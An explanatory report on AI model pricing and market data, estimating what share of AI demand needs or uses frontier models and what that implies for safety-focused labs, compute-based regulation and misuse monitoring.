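# How Much AI Demand Needs Frontier Models, and What That Means for Safety

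## What it means for a task to need a frontier model

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is an AI system that reads and writes text, including computer code. Developers sell a few very capable models at high prices and many others for much less. A frontier model is one of the most capable models on sale at a given date, and a cheaper model is any model that sells well below frontier prices. The share of AI work that needs a frontier model matters for AI safety. For the same body of work, that share can be near 10% or near 99%, depending on what one counts, and much of the difference comes from how companies charge.

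### How companies charge for models

Developers bill by the token. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, the price list of a Chinese developer, describes a token as the smallest unit of text that the model recognizes: a word, a number or even a punctuation mark. Most lists give three rates per million tokens. Input tokens are the text that the model reads, such as instructions, a question or a long document. Output tokens are the text it writes, and they typically cost four or five times as much as input. Cached input is text that the model has already processed and the company has kept in memory, so the buyer pays only a small fraction of the ordinary rate to have the model read it again. OpenAI, in the rate card for its business customers, adds the three together:

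cost = (input tokens × input rate + cached tokens × cached rate + output tokens × output rate) ÷ 1,000,000

Output includes the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of traffic on OpenRouter, counts this text as "reasoning tokens". (OpenRouter is a gateway, a service that passes requests to many companies' models.) A buyer who asks for more thorough reasoning pays the same rate per token but usually buys more tokens.

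The table gives prices from late 2026, in dollars per million tokens. Anthropic's prices come from its *Claude Fable 5.2* product page, and OpenAI's come from its *Flagship models* list and rate card. The price for DeepSeek's model comes from Yotta Labs (2026), a company that hosts open models.

| Model | Weights | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | closed | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 |
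| GPT-6.2 Astra | closed | 8.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | closed | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (peak hours) | open | 0.30 | 0.006 | 1.20 |
| GPT-6 Luna | closed | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

Fable 5.2 costs 80 times as much per token as GPT-6 Luna. A single model can also sell at several prices. OpenAI charges double for faster replies and takes 30% off for buyers who can wait two hours, or 40% off for those who can wait eight. DeepSeek halves its rates outside peak hours. Many people pay a monthly subscription with a usage allowance, so they never see a token price.

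The "weights" column refers to the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it, so many hosting companies can compete to sell access to the same one. The developer of a closed model does not release the weights, so customers can use the model only through that developer or its partners.

The cost of using a model depends as much on how people use it as on its listed prices. In a chat, a person sends a question and reads a reply, while an agent is a model that works through many steps and uses tools, such as a code editor, to finish a task. At each step, the agent's software sends the model the whole record of the work so far, so the model processes the early material again. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the record is 100,000 tokens long after 50 steps, but the model has processed 2.55 million tokens in total. At Fable 5.2's ordinary input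 rate, that would cost $20.40, or about $1.29 if the model reads everything except the new material from the cache.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with eight models on 500 real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. On average, an agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens on one problem as a model used in a conversation about code. Input tokens accounted for most of the cost, even with caching.

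### What need depends on

A task needs a frontier model when the cheapest model that would complete it to the buyer's standard is a frontier model. Frontier need is the share of all work that consists of such tasks.

"Cheapest" has to refer to the finished job, since a model with a low price per token may use many more tokens or fail more often. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, give the idea an exact form. Let C be the average cost of one attempt by model m at problem p, and R the probability that the attempt succeeds. A buyer who keeps trying until an answer is right needs 1/R attempts on average, and so pays

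v(m, p) = C / R

If a model can never solve the problem, v is infinite. The cheapest model is the one with the lowest v, and it varies by problem. Erol and colleagues estimate that adding two-digit numbers costs about $0.00005 a problem with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, and about $0.02 with o1, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model. For AIME, a hard mathematics contest, they allowed the buyer to use a human expert wherever that cost less, and a problem then cost $15.33 with the Llama model and $2.85 with o1.

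The formula assumes that the buyer can recognize a wrong answer for free and try again. A mathematics contest has an answer key. A hospital may learn of a mistake only after it has done harm, and for such cases Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, put a dollar price on each error. Leaving aside delay, which they also price, a request costs C + λe on average, where e is the model's error rate and λ is the price of an error. The more accurate, more expensive model is then the better buy when

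λ > (C_frontier − C_cheaper) / (e_cheaper − e_frontier)

If a request costs $0.25 on a frontier model and $0.015 on a cheaper one that errs five percentage points more often, the frontier model is worth the extra money only when an error costs more than $4.70. Zellinger and Thomson suggest that an error in medical notes probably costs more than $100 and an error in an online shop's search perhaps $1. By those estimates, the medical notes need the frontier model and the shop's search does not, even if the two requests are equally hard.

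One paper concludes that buyers who automate meaningful human work should typically use the most powerful model available, because errors cost so much more than tokens. In its test on difficult mathematics questions, reasoning models were worth their higher price once a mistake cost more than one cent, provided that waiting cost nothing. With waiting priced at $10 a minute, the threshold rose to $10. If the paper is right, the tasks that need a frontier model considerably outnumber those that look hard. But the argument depends on the frontier model making fewer errors than a cheaper one. Where it doesn't, paying extra isn't justified however much an error costs, and this is probably true of a fair amount of routine work. The gap in error rates has to be measured for each workload, meaning each recurring kind of job, such as transcribing calls or writing code.

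Whether a task needs a frontier model also depends on when it is done. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined benchmark results with price lists from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. At that pace, a job that costs $5 this year would cost between $0.50 and $1 next year. Over the same period, the cost of running the best models on those benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models grew larger and reasoned at greater length.

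Any given task tends to stop needing a frontier model over time, but each new model may make many new tasks possible. On the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of remote knowledge work, Anthropic reports scores of 17.9% for Fable 5.1 and 41.3% for its successor, Fable 5.2. Newly possible tasks need a frontier model at first, so price trends alone don't determine whether the share of AI demand that needs one rises or falls.

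### What buyers choose

Frontier use is the share of work that buyers send to frontier models, whether or not the work needs them. Traffic records can show frontier use but not frontier need. *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?* (Selland, 2026), which analyzes about six weeks of OpenRouter data, points out that the records capture the capability buyers chose, which may differ from the capability their work required.

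Selland thinks that corporate inertia leads companies to overpay, since nobody loses a job for buying the expensive option. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that most firms concentrate their use on a single model. A firm that picks its one model for its hardest job will send the easy jobs there too. (A firm that picks a cheap one will make the opposite mistake.)

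Budgets reduce the use of frontier models, so usage records can understate the need for them. The Next Web's *The AI race has quietly stopped being about who has the biggest* (2026) reported in July that companies' AI bills had tripled although token prices had collapsed, because agents use so many more tokens, and that some companies had capped employees' spending. An employee who has reached the cap may give a job that needs a frontier model to a cheaper one and accept a worse result, or may do it by hand. Neither choice is recorded as frontier use.

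Buyers also respond to falling prices by moving to better models. asator's German blog post *LLMs werden radikal billiger* quotes a later version of the study by Demirer and colleagues, in which the token-weighted median benchmark score of the models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. The rise could be due to harder work or to buyers taking better quality for the same money.

### Requests, tokens and spending

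Even if everyone agreed on which tasks need a frontier model, their share of demand would depend on whether it was measured in requests, tokens or spending. For example, a company might make 100 requests in a day, 90 easy and 10 hard. For simplicity, assume each model has a single price per token. Each easy request uses 1,000 tokens on a cheaper model at $0.30 per million, so together they use 90,000 tokens and cost 2.7 cents. Each hard request uses 50,000 tokens on a frontier model at $5 per million, so together they use 500,000 tokens and cost $2.50. Hard requests are then 10% of requests, about 85% of tokens and about 99% of spending.

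If the company finds that five of the ten hard requests never needed the frontier model and moves them to the cheaper one, the frontier model's share of spending falls from 99% to about 92%. Its developer's income from this customer falls by half, from $2.50 to $1.25. A frontier model can therefore keep a high share of a customer's spending while its developer loses much of the revenue. Shares also depend on the unit of measurement in real data. On Vercel's gateway, open-weight models handled 36% of tokens in July 2026 but received only about 9% of spending.

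Token use is also a poor measure of difficulty. Bai and colleagues found that two runs on the same problem could differ by a factor of up to 30 in tokens. In the runs that used the most tokens, the agent often kept reopening and re-editing the same files. Human ratings of difficulty predicted token use only weakly (a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Of the tasks that experts expected to take a developer under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. Real workloads therefore don't divide into easy, short requests and hard, long ones as neatly as the invented company's do.

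### Four ways to draw the line

Analysts rarely observe capability directly, so they classify models as frontier or not by something easier to observe. Four such criteria are common, and each misclassifies some models.

| Line | Example | What it misclassifies |
|---|---|---|
| Price band | Selland: $5 or more per million tokens | Capable models after a price cut; models such as GPT-6.2 Sol, which is below $5 on input and above it on output |
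| Product name | Anthropic's Fable, OpenAI's Astra | Requests that a different model answers under the same product name |
| Closed or open weights | Aubakirova and colleagues | Cheap closed models, which look like frontier models; strong open ones, which do not |
| Benchmark score | Demirer and colleagues: tiers of "intelligence" | Models that are strong at some kinds of work and weaker at others |

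Selland encountered the problem with price bands himself. In August 2026, one vendor cut a model's price from $5 to $2.50 and, four days later, to $2. The cuts moved 1.64 trillion tokens a week out of his top band, even though no buyer had changed behavior.

Product names have a similar weakness. In ChatGPT's business plans, the option named GPT-6 runs on the mid-priced Sol, and only GPT-6 Pro runs on Astra. Anthropic's safeguards pass many Fable requests about biology and cybersecurity to older, less capable Opus models.

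The distinction between closed and open weights is the easiest to misread, because people often assume that closed models are strong and open ones are weak. NeuronFeed, summarizing a report by Mozilla, gives the open-weight Kimi K3 a score of 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks, against 61 for Claude Opus 5, the leader at the time. Open models are also not always much cheaper. Tunguz (2026), an investor, found the median open-weight frontier model only about 15% cheaper than the closed GPT-5.2. Demirer and colleagues found a 90% discount when comparing open and closed models of the same measured intelligence, which is the better comparison for a buyer with a fixed standard. A closed model is not necessarily a frontier model, either. GPT-6 Luna is closed, but its ordinary input and output prices are lower than even the off-peak prices of the open DeepSeek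 V4.1 Flash.

A benchmark score comes closest to the definition of a frontier model, but which model ranks first depends on the benchmark. In Anthropic's comparison, Fable 5.2 leads on the coding tests, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beats it on business workflows by 53.9% to 51.4%. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 rates slightly higher on one measure of knowledge work, and Anthropic recommends that customers start with Opus 5.5 for most everyday work.

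Economists use "frontier" in another sense. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) describes an "AI Economic Frontier", the highest performance available at each price, and counts eight developers on it, whereas three years earlier there were two. A very cheap model can be on that frontier if no model at the same price performs better.

The answers to three safety questions depend on these shares. The first is whether safety-focused labs, whose stated mission puts reducing AI risk first, can earn enough from frontier models if buyers can do most of their work without them. The second is whether laws that place duties on developers only above a set amount of training compute, the computation used to train a model, cover the models that people mostly use. The third is whether people who use AI for dangerous ends need frontier models, which their developers can monitor, or whether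 cheaper and open-weight models are good enough for them.

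## What traffic and spending records show

A few companies can see which models other companies use. Gateways pass on requests and can count tokens, while payment firms and sellers of market data see bills and can count dollars. In fall 2026, open-weight models handled more than 70% of tokens on two large gateways, OpenRouter's and Vercel's, but most of the spending still went to closed models. The share that went to frontier models is harder to establish, and published figures range from about 3% of tokens to about 70% of spending.

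### The move to open-weight models

OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* covers the gateway's traffic from December 2025 through November 2026. The gateway handled 209 billion requests totaling 3.13 quadrillion tokens, about 25 times the 127 trillion tokens of the previous twelve months. Nearly half of the year's tokens came in the last eight full weeks, so any average over the year mostly reflects autumn traffic.

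Open-weight models handled 31% of tokens on OpenRouter in the week of December 1, 2025, about where the 2025 edition by Aubakirova and colleagues left off. Their share was 73% in the week of November 9, 2026, and 78% two weeks later. Closed models still account for nearly three quarters of customer spending on the platform.

A single model accounts for much of the open-weight total. On OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, a live list, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 processed 77.8 trillion tokens in the week to December 7, 28% less than in the week before. It must have processed about 108 trillion in the last week of November, when the whole gateway carried about 250 trillion. Without it, the open-weight share for that November week would have been roughly 61% instead of 78%. Anthropic and OpenAI had one model each in the top ten. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was fourth with 9.8 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's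 very cheap GPT-6 Luna was sixth. Their most expensive models, Fable and Astra, did not make the list.

The rise of agents explains much of the growth in tokens. OpenRouter scores each API key (the credential that identifies a customer's program) on seven signals, such as how often it uses tools and how quickly one request follows another. It labels a key agentic if it scores at least 0.5 out of 1. The label is based only on the key's behavior, so a person may still be supervising it closely. Agentic keys accounted for 19% of tokens in December 2025 and 79% in November 2026. Their share of spending rose from about a fifth to 54%. They accounted for only 21% of requests, so agents' share of AI use looks much smaller when measured by requests than by tokens or spending.

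In October, the average request had 86,200 tokens on agentic keys and about 3,500 on human keys. Input made up 99% of agentic tokens, and much of that input was cached. Compared with cached input, ordinary input on OpenRouter costs nearly eight times as much and output costs 28 times as much. In early January, tokens cost $1.00 per million on agentic keys and $0.82 on human keys. By the week of November 9, those prices had fallen to $0.12 and $0.41.

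Token counts exaggerate how much AI use has grown. From early January to late November, paid tokens on OpenRouter grew 52-fold while spending grew 8.4-fold, so the average price per token fell by 84%. That fall reflects both cheaper models and cheaper kinds of token. Closed models' revenue on OpenRouter still rose at least about sixfold. Even if they had received all the spending in January, their three-quarters share in November would be about six times as much money.

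OpenRouter's customers are developers and companies that chose a service built for switching between models, so they are probably more willing to switch than most buyers. Its records leave out ChatGPT subscribers and companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. OpenRouter says it isn't the whole market.

### From a share of tokens to a share of spending

Simple arithmetic connects the two shares. Suppose frontier models handle a share s of all tokens, and that their average token costs r times as much as the average token on other models. If a gateway carries T tokens and the other models cost p per token, customers spend sT × rp on frontier models and (1 − s)T × p on the rest. T and p cancel out, which leaves

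frontier share of spending = sr / (sr + 1 − s)

The same formula works for any group of models, such as one developer's. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that in July Anthropic's models handled 29.8% of tokens at 4.4 times the average price of all other developers' tokens. With s = 0.298 and r = 4.4, the formula gives 1.311 / (1.311 + 0.702), or 65.1% of spending, which matches Vercel's own figure. The match shows that the published numbers are consistent, but it isn't independent evidence for any of them, because Vercel calculates price by dividing spending by tokens.

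The formula is more useful when a source gives only two of the three quantities. On OpenRouter, closed models had about 27% of tokens and nearly three quarters of spending, so their average token must have cost about eight times as much as an open one. At that ratio, closed models would still take half of all spending if their share of tokens fell to 11%. If they kept 27% of tokens but cost only three times as much as open models, their share of spending would fall to 53%.

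The ratio r compares what buyers pay on average, so it depends on their mix of cached input, ordinary input and output, and can differ a lot from the ratio of list prices. Agentic traffic is a large group with a low r. Agentic keys accounted for 79% of OpenRouter's tokens in November, at about 0.29 times the average price per token for human keys, which implies that they accounted for 52% of spending. The reported share is 54%, and the gap is probably due to keys that OpenRouter classes as neither agentic nor human.

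### Vercel's monthly indexes

Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, publishes a monthly index of the previous month's traffic on its AI gateway. The first issue, *AI Gateway production index* (2026), drew on data from more than 200,000 teams. Most of them are building software for others, so the data describe working applications more than experiments.

The table shows open-weight models' shares in 2026. The June figures come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), and the August figures come from Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026). The last column is calculated from the other two using the formula.

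| Month | Share of tokens | Share of spending | Closed price ÷ open price |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11%, later revised to 13% | under 4% | at least 3 |
| June | 29% | just under 4% | about 10 |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | about 6 |
| August | 56% | 14% | about 7.8 |

In October, the German technology news site heise online (2026) reported that open-weight models had passed 70% of tokens in the latest index. If closed tokens still cost 7.8 times as much as open ones, closed models' share of spending would have been at most 77%, close to the figure on OpenRouter. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) also calculated a ratio of 7.8 for August in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*.

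Through June, open-weight models gained tokens but almost no revenue. In July, customers adopted two open models that were more capable, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2. These cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's and accounted for nearly all the growth in open-weight spending that month. Vercel considers them the first open models to do a meaningful share of the work that had been going to closed ones.

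Most of the earlier growth in open-weight share came at the expense of cheap closed models. Between April and July, Google's share of Vercel's tokens fell from 38% to under 11%, while DeepSeek's rose from less than 1% to about a quarter. Google's traffic had been mostly Gemini Flash, a low-priced model, and customers replaced it with an even cheaper one. Anthropic's share rose over the same months, from 26% to nearly 30%. Buyers on this gateway mostly weren't leaving frontier models, at least until July, so a rising open-weight share is poor evidence of such a shift.

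Customers often change which models they use. The average price per token fell by 13.6% in July, and Vercel calculates that it would have stayed level if customers had kept June's mix of models. Three quarters of users above 10 million tokens a month changed at least a tenth of their mix. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports from Vercel's data that a model's half-life is now six weeks and that most traffic runs on models less than two months old.

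Turnover looks much slower in some other records. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* (2026) found that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, was still the most common model in the company's customers' request traces in March 2026. Datadog, which sells software that monitors applications, counted requests. An old application that sends many short requests to the model it launched with therefore has far more weight in this data than it would in a count of tokens.

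Vercel classifies spending and tokens by provider, and counts only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai as open, because they serve their own open models on the gateway. Tokens from open models hosted by other companies don't count as open, so the true open-weight share is somewhat higher than reported. Vercel also values every request at the developer's published price, whatever the customer paid. If large customers get discounts from Anthropic or OpenAI, the reported closed share of spending is too high.

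### How much goes to the most expensive models

Closed models include cheap ones such as GPT-6 Luna, so the closed share overestimates frontier use wherever few frontier models are open. Analysts have tried several narrower definitions of frontier use.

Selland sorted tokens by the price of the model used, based on daily figures he collected from early August to mid-September 2026 from OpenRouter, which then offered about 400 models. By input price, about 80% of tokens went to models that cost less than $1 per million tokens, and 3.3% went to models that cost $5 or more. When he sorted the same tokens by output price, only 57% were below $1 and 10.5% were at $5 or above. Neither method is clearly right. Nearly all agentic tokens are input, which favors sorting by input price, but output makes up a larger share of the bill than of the tokens.

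In Selland's data, the share of tokens going to models priced at $5 and above (by input price) fell from 6.1% to 2.4% in five weeks. Volume in that band fell by 34%, or 1.53 trillion tokens a week, while traffic on the whole gateway grew by 68%. The fall in volume was caused by the August price cut on a single model, which moved more than 1.53 trillion tokens a week out of the band. When Selland held that model's price at its starting level, volume in the band rose by 2%, though its share would still have fallen to about 3.7% because other traffic grew so fast. Buyers kept using expensive models, but almost none of the new traffic went to them.

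He found similar problems in the data. OpenRouter names only its top 50 models and groups the rest in one row, so a model that drops to 51st seems to vanish. Four models that together handled 1.07 trillion tokens a week disappeared this way, and their successors arrived with 1.09 trillion. Many open models also have several hosts with different prices. One popular model's price crossed the $0.10 line seven times in forty days as traffic moved between hosts, and each crossing shifted 8% to 14% of the day's tokens into another price band.

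Tunguz instead used benchmark scores to decide which models were near the frontier. Those models handled about 17.5% of named OpenRouter tokens in the first thirteen weeks of his data and 14.6% in the last thirteen. In mid-August, the typical token ran on a model with about 77% of the top score on the Artificial Analysis index and cost about a fortieth as much as one from Claude Fable 5. He cautions that such data miss first-party traffic, which doesn't go through a gateway like OpenRouter.

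Models can rank differently by price and by benchmark score, as they did when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 costs about half as much per token as Fable 5. According to Kitson, Fable 5's share of spending on Vercel's gateway fell from 13.2% in July to 4.9% in August, while Opus 5 took 22.5%. Nine in ten teams that had been using Fable 5 cut back on it, and more of them moved to Opus 5 than to any other model. These buyers left the top tier by price, but perhaps not by benchmark score, since Opus 5 led the Artificial Analysis index for a time.

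Demand for the most expensive models recovered a little in September, when new ones arrived. GPT-6 Astra cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, but within two days of joining Vercel's gateway it accounted for a third of spending on OpenAI's models there. Over its first 12 days it accounted for 7.7% of all spending on the gateway, and Claude Fable 5.1, launched two days earlier at the same price, accounted for 3.7%. Together that is roughly 11%, which is the frontier share for OpenAI and Anthropic if only each developer's most expensive model counts as frontier. All of Anthropic's models combined had accounted for 64% of spending the month before.

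### What businesses pay for

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment to American businesses, uses a much wider definition. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) counts Anthropic's Opus and Fable and OpenAI's Sol and Astra as frontier models. These models made up 69.5% of AI spending by Ramp's customers in October 2026, up from 67.7%. That month, the average price per million tokens fell by 21% and total AI spending rose by only 1.65%.

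Much of the gap between 11% and 69.5% comes from including Opus and Sol. Moving the mid-priced Sol to the cheaper group would lower the frontier share. The list also has no models from Google or SpaceXAI, and adding their best ones would raise the share. Ramp's customers are not a random sample of companies, and a few very heavy buyers dominate the totals.

Few of those customers pay model-serving platforms, which give access to open models and are the most visible way to buy them. Using Ramp's data, Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reported that 6.1% of businesses that spent anything on AI in July paid such a platform, up from 4.5% in January.

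YipitData's *The AI Cost-Cutting Narrative Is Loud* (2026) found even less spending on open models. YipitData, which sells market data to investors, examined nearly 3,000 small and mid-sized customers of Amazon's and Google's clouds, with about $3 billion of cloud spending between them. It expected these firms to switch first, since they tend to watch costs and can change course quickly. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's models dominated, and YipitData calls spending on Kimi, DeepSeek, Qwen and other open models a rounding error.

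That result is weaker than it sounds. The panel leaves out Microsoft's cloud, and Amazon and Google bills would not include DeepSeek purchases made through OpenRouter or from DeepSeek itself. A firm that runs a downloaded open model on rented servers pays for computing, which probably doesn't appear as model spending. The report also dates from July, the month Kimi K3 came out and open models first took a noticeable share of spending on Vercel. Still, the result suggests that ordinary corporate buyers were well behind gateway users in adopting open models, at least until the summer.

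Databricks, a data-software company, publishes an index that could eventually settle some of this. It covers thousands of large organizations that use the company's gateway, and the November update tracks tokens and spending. Databricks counts a model as open regardless of who hosts it, which avoids Vercel's undercount. It also prices cached input at the cached rate, which matters a great deal for agents. But its comparison of open and closed models covers only models that Databricks hosts, while its figures for each developer's share include traffic to outside providers. In the comparison, a company that sends its Claude requests straight to Anthropic would therefore look more dependent on open models than it is.

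### Which work the money goes to

Software development accounts for most of the spending. In October, engineering teams made 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer support came next among the figures Kharazian gives, at 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June. He expects support work to rely on cheaper and faster models. If he is right, and support spending keeps growing faster than engineering spending, the frontier share should fall even if engineers keep using the same models.

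Coding is also where cheap and expensive models coexist most clearly. In July, DeepSeek's models processed nearly a third of coding tokens on Vercel's gateway, while Anthropic received more than four fifths of the spending. Teams may be giving the easy parts of a job to DeepSeek and the hard parts to Claude, or two sets of customers with different budgets may be doing similar work. Totals by model developer can't distinguish between these explanations, which have opposite implications for how much coding needs a frontier model.

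Token costs also vary among other workloads. In June, back-office agents, which handle a company's internal administration, used 5% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway but accounted for 14% of spending. In July, their share of spending was still about two and a half times their share of tokens. Business applications used 46% of tokens and accounted for 60% of spending in June, while consumer applications used 43% of tokens and accounted for 26% of spending. On average, a token therefore cost a little more than twice as much in business applications as in consumer applications.

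Vercel attributes this pattern to how serious mistakes are in each kind of work. A personal assistant's error affects one user, who can quickly correct it, while an error in back-office work may have legal or financial consequences. That agrees with Zellinger and Thomson's formula. But Vercel doesn't observe errors or their consequences, and other explanations are possible. Business software may need longer answers, which raise the average cost per token on any model, or its developers may have larger budgets.

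The first index is also weak evidence for the claim. Its April figures give back-office agents 15% of tokens and 6% of cost, which would make them cheap per token, but the accompanying text describes spending on them as paying for stronger reasoning. Across all categories, the token shares add up to about 120% and the cost shares to about 80%. Vercel may have switched the two columns for some categories. The June figures don't have this problem, so they are better to use.

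### Why the figures disagree

The table sets the main estimates side by side.

| Source | Whose use | Date in 2026 | What counts as the upper group | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selland | OpenRouter customers | August–September | $5 or more per million tokens | 3.3% of tokens by input price, 10.5% by output price |
| Tunguz | OpenRouter customers | to August | near the top benchmark score | about 15% of tokens |
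| OpenRouter | OpenRouter customers | November | closed models | 27% of tokens, nearly 75% of spending |
| Kitson, from Vercel | teams building applications | August | all but four open-weight developers | 44% of tokens, 86% of spending |
| Kharazian | American businesses using Ramp | October | Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra | 69.5% of spending |
| YipitData | cloud customers | July | closed models | nearly all spending |

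Tunguz's 15% of tokens and Kharazian's 69.5% of spending could both be true of the same buyers if frontier tokens cost about 13 times as much as other tokens. That is plausible, since in August a Fable 5 token cost 40 times as much as the typical OpenRouter token, and an Opus 5 token perhaps 20 times as much. The two sources cover different buyers, so this shows only that their figures are compatible.

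The frontier share depends about as much on which models count as frontier as on the unit of measurement. Measured by spending, the share is roughly 11% if only Astra and Fable count, and about 70% if Opus and Sol count too. Both definitions are defensible. The narrow one suits questions about whether anyone will pay for the very best model, and the wide one suits questions about whether the leading developers can keep selling at high prices. Definitions based on open and closed weights are less useful for either purpose, but they are the most common because they are the easiest to apply.

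The remaining differences come from which buyers each source covers and when the data were collected. Gateways attract buyers who compare prices, while corporate card and cloud billing records cover companies that sign up with one or two large vendors. No public dataset combines these groups in their true proportions. Dates matter more than in most markets because shares can change quickly. The open-weight share of Vercel's tokens rose by 20 percentage points between July and August.

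### Why none of the records measures need

All of these figures describe the use of frontier models, but none of the records includes a test of whether a cheaper model would have done the same job well enough.

Vercel comes close to claiming otherwise. It describes Anthropic's higher price as the gap between what cheap models can do and what customers need done, and argues that customers aren't locked in, because changing models on its gateway takes one line of code. The argument has some force, because so many teams changed their mix of models in July that habit alone can't explain why Anthropic kept 65% of spending. If a DeepSeek model had been just as good for all of that work, many more teams would probably have noticed.

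Changing the line of code is quick, but finding out whether the new model makes more mistakes can take much longer and may not seem worthwhile while budgets are growing. Teams paid Fable 5's price in July, which by Vercel's reasoning means they needed it. A month later, nine in ten of them had cut back, many in favor of Opus 5, which was half the price. The spending data don't show whether Opus 5 was good enough for work that had needed Fable 5, in which case the need lasted a few weeks, or whether some of that work had never needed Fable 5.

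Some of the token use counted as demand is waste. Databricks reports that it cut its own agent costs by $1 million a year by spending an hour fixing bugs in the software tools its agents used.

Cheaper models' share of tokens also doesn't measure what those models can do, because failed attempts use tokens too. If a cheap model needs three tries at a job that a frontier model would finish in one, it uses three times the tokens for the same result. So the 78% of OpenRouter's tokens that went to open-weight models in late November doesn't show how much work open models can do to the standard buyers want.

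Selland proposes a direct test that would run real business tasks, such as extracting fields from documents or writing database queries, on progressively cheaper models to find the cheapest one that still passes each task. The passing standard would have to be public before the results came in, so that nobody could adjust it afterwards.

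## Economic estimates of what buyers would switch

Economists can rarely run a company's work on a cheaper model, so they infer what the company needs from what it buys. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) represents each potential customer's need as a reservation quality, q\*. The customer pays for a model only if the model's quality, q, is at least q\*.

A purchase shows only that q ≥ q\*. Buyers reveal more about their needs when a cheaper model arrives or a popular one disappears. A buyer who moves to a cheaper model and stays there probably didn't need the better one. A buyer who doesn't switch is harder to interpret, because the reason could be habit or distrust rather than need.

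### Demand by model capability

Demirer and colleagues used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud. They collected prices and token counts for several hundred models from OpenRouter's public pages, including copies in the Internet Archive. OpenRouter also sorts a random sample of requests into uses such as programming, law and translation. The Azure data cover each firm's daily use from July 2023 to June 2025. Azure's customers probably include more established companies than OpenRouter's, but Azure offered far fewer models.

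Neither source measures how good a model is, so the authors used each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time combined eight benchmarks of knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and similar skills. They found scores for 48.9% of OpenRouter's models, which handled 87.2% of its tokens. They assigned every token the score of the model that processed it, however easy the task was.

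In December 2025, about 90% of tokens ran on models scoring 0.6 or less, while the best model scored above 0.7. Demand on Azure was also mostly below the frontier. On OpenRouter, the average score was 0.51 for programming and 0.47 for science, but only 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. Demirer and colleagues conclude that for many uses the extra capability of a frontier model doesn't seem to justify its price.

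These averages are weaker evidence about individual tasks, because firms rarely match the model to the task. Even on Azure, most firms that used several models gave one of them over 90% of their work. An average of 0.51 for programming could therefore come from firms that each chose a middling model for a mix of hard and easy tasks.

Buyers also don't always pay more for work where mistakes cost more. They paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimization and $0.16 for legal work, slightly less than for translation. If the cost of an error determined which model people chose, as in Zellinger and Thomson's formula, legal work should have one of the highest prices. Perhaps most of the legal tokens came from reading documents in bulk, where a person checks the result.

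### What the price elasticity measures

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the quantity people buy when the price rises by 1%. It is hard to estimate for AI models because better models cost more and attract more use, which makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are.

Demirer and colleagues got around this by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model at different prices, which holds the model itself constant. Their equation is roughly

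log(tokens) = β × log(price) + effects of speed, delay and context length + fixed effects

where β is the elasticity and context length is the amount of text that the model can take in at once. The fixed effects remove anything permanent about one host's version of a model, and anything that affected a model everywhere on a given day, such as publicity. With 32,539 daily observations, β was −0.55 when the authors controlled only for the date and −1.08 when they compared hosts of the same model. With the full set of controls it was −1.11.

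An elasticity of −1 is the dividing line for the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient use of a resource raises total consumption of it. If the price per token halves and the elasticity is −1.11, buyers use about 2.16 times as many tokens and spend 8% more. If the elasticity is −0.55, they use 1.46 times as many and spend 27% less. In a competitive market, where price equals cost, higher spending also means that AI uses more computing power and energy in total.

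The estimate is too imprecise to show whether a price cut would raise or lower spending at even a single host. Its standard error is 0.22, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.68 to −1.54. If the price halved, spending could change by anything from a 20% fall to a 45% rise. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically, so part of the measured response doesn't come from buyers' decisions.

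The elasticity of total demand must be smaller than that of demand for a single host. A host that cuts its price gains customers from other hosts of the same model, but no host gains customers this way when they all cut prices together. Demirer and colleagues therefore think a short-run Jevons effect is unlikely across the market, though they leave open a long-run one, since firms take time to find uses for AI. Spending on OpenRouter did rise steeply in 2026 while the average token became much cheaper. The rise can't be attributed to a Jevons effect alone, because new customers, better models and the spread of agents also raised demand over the same months.

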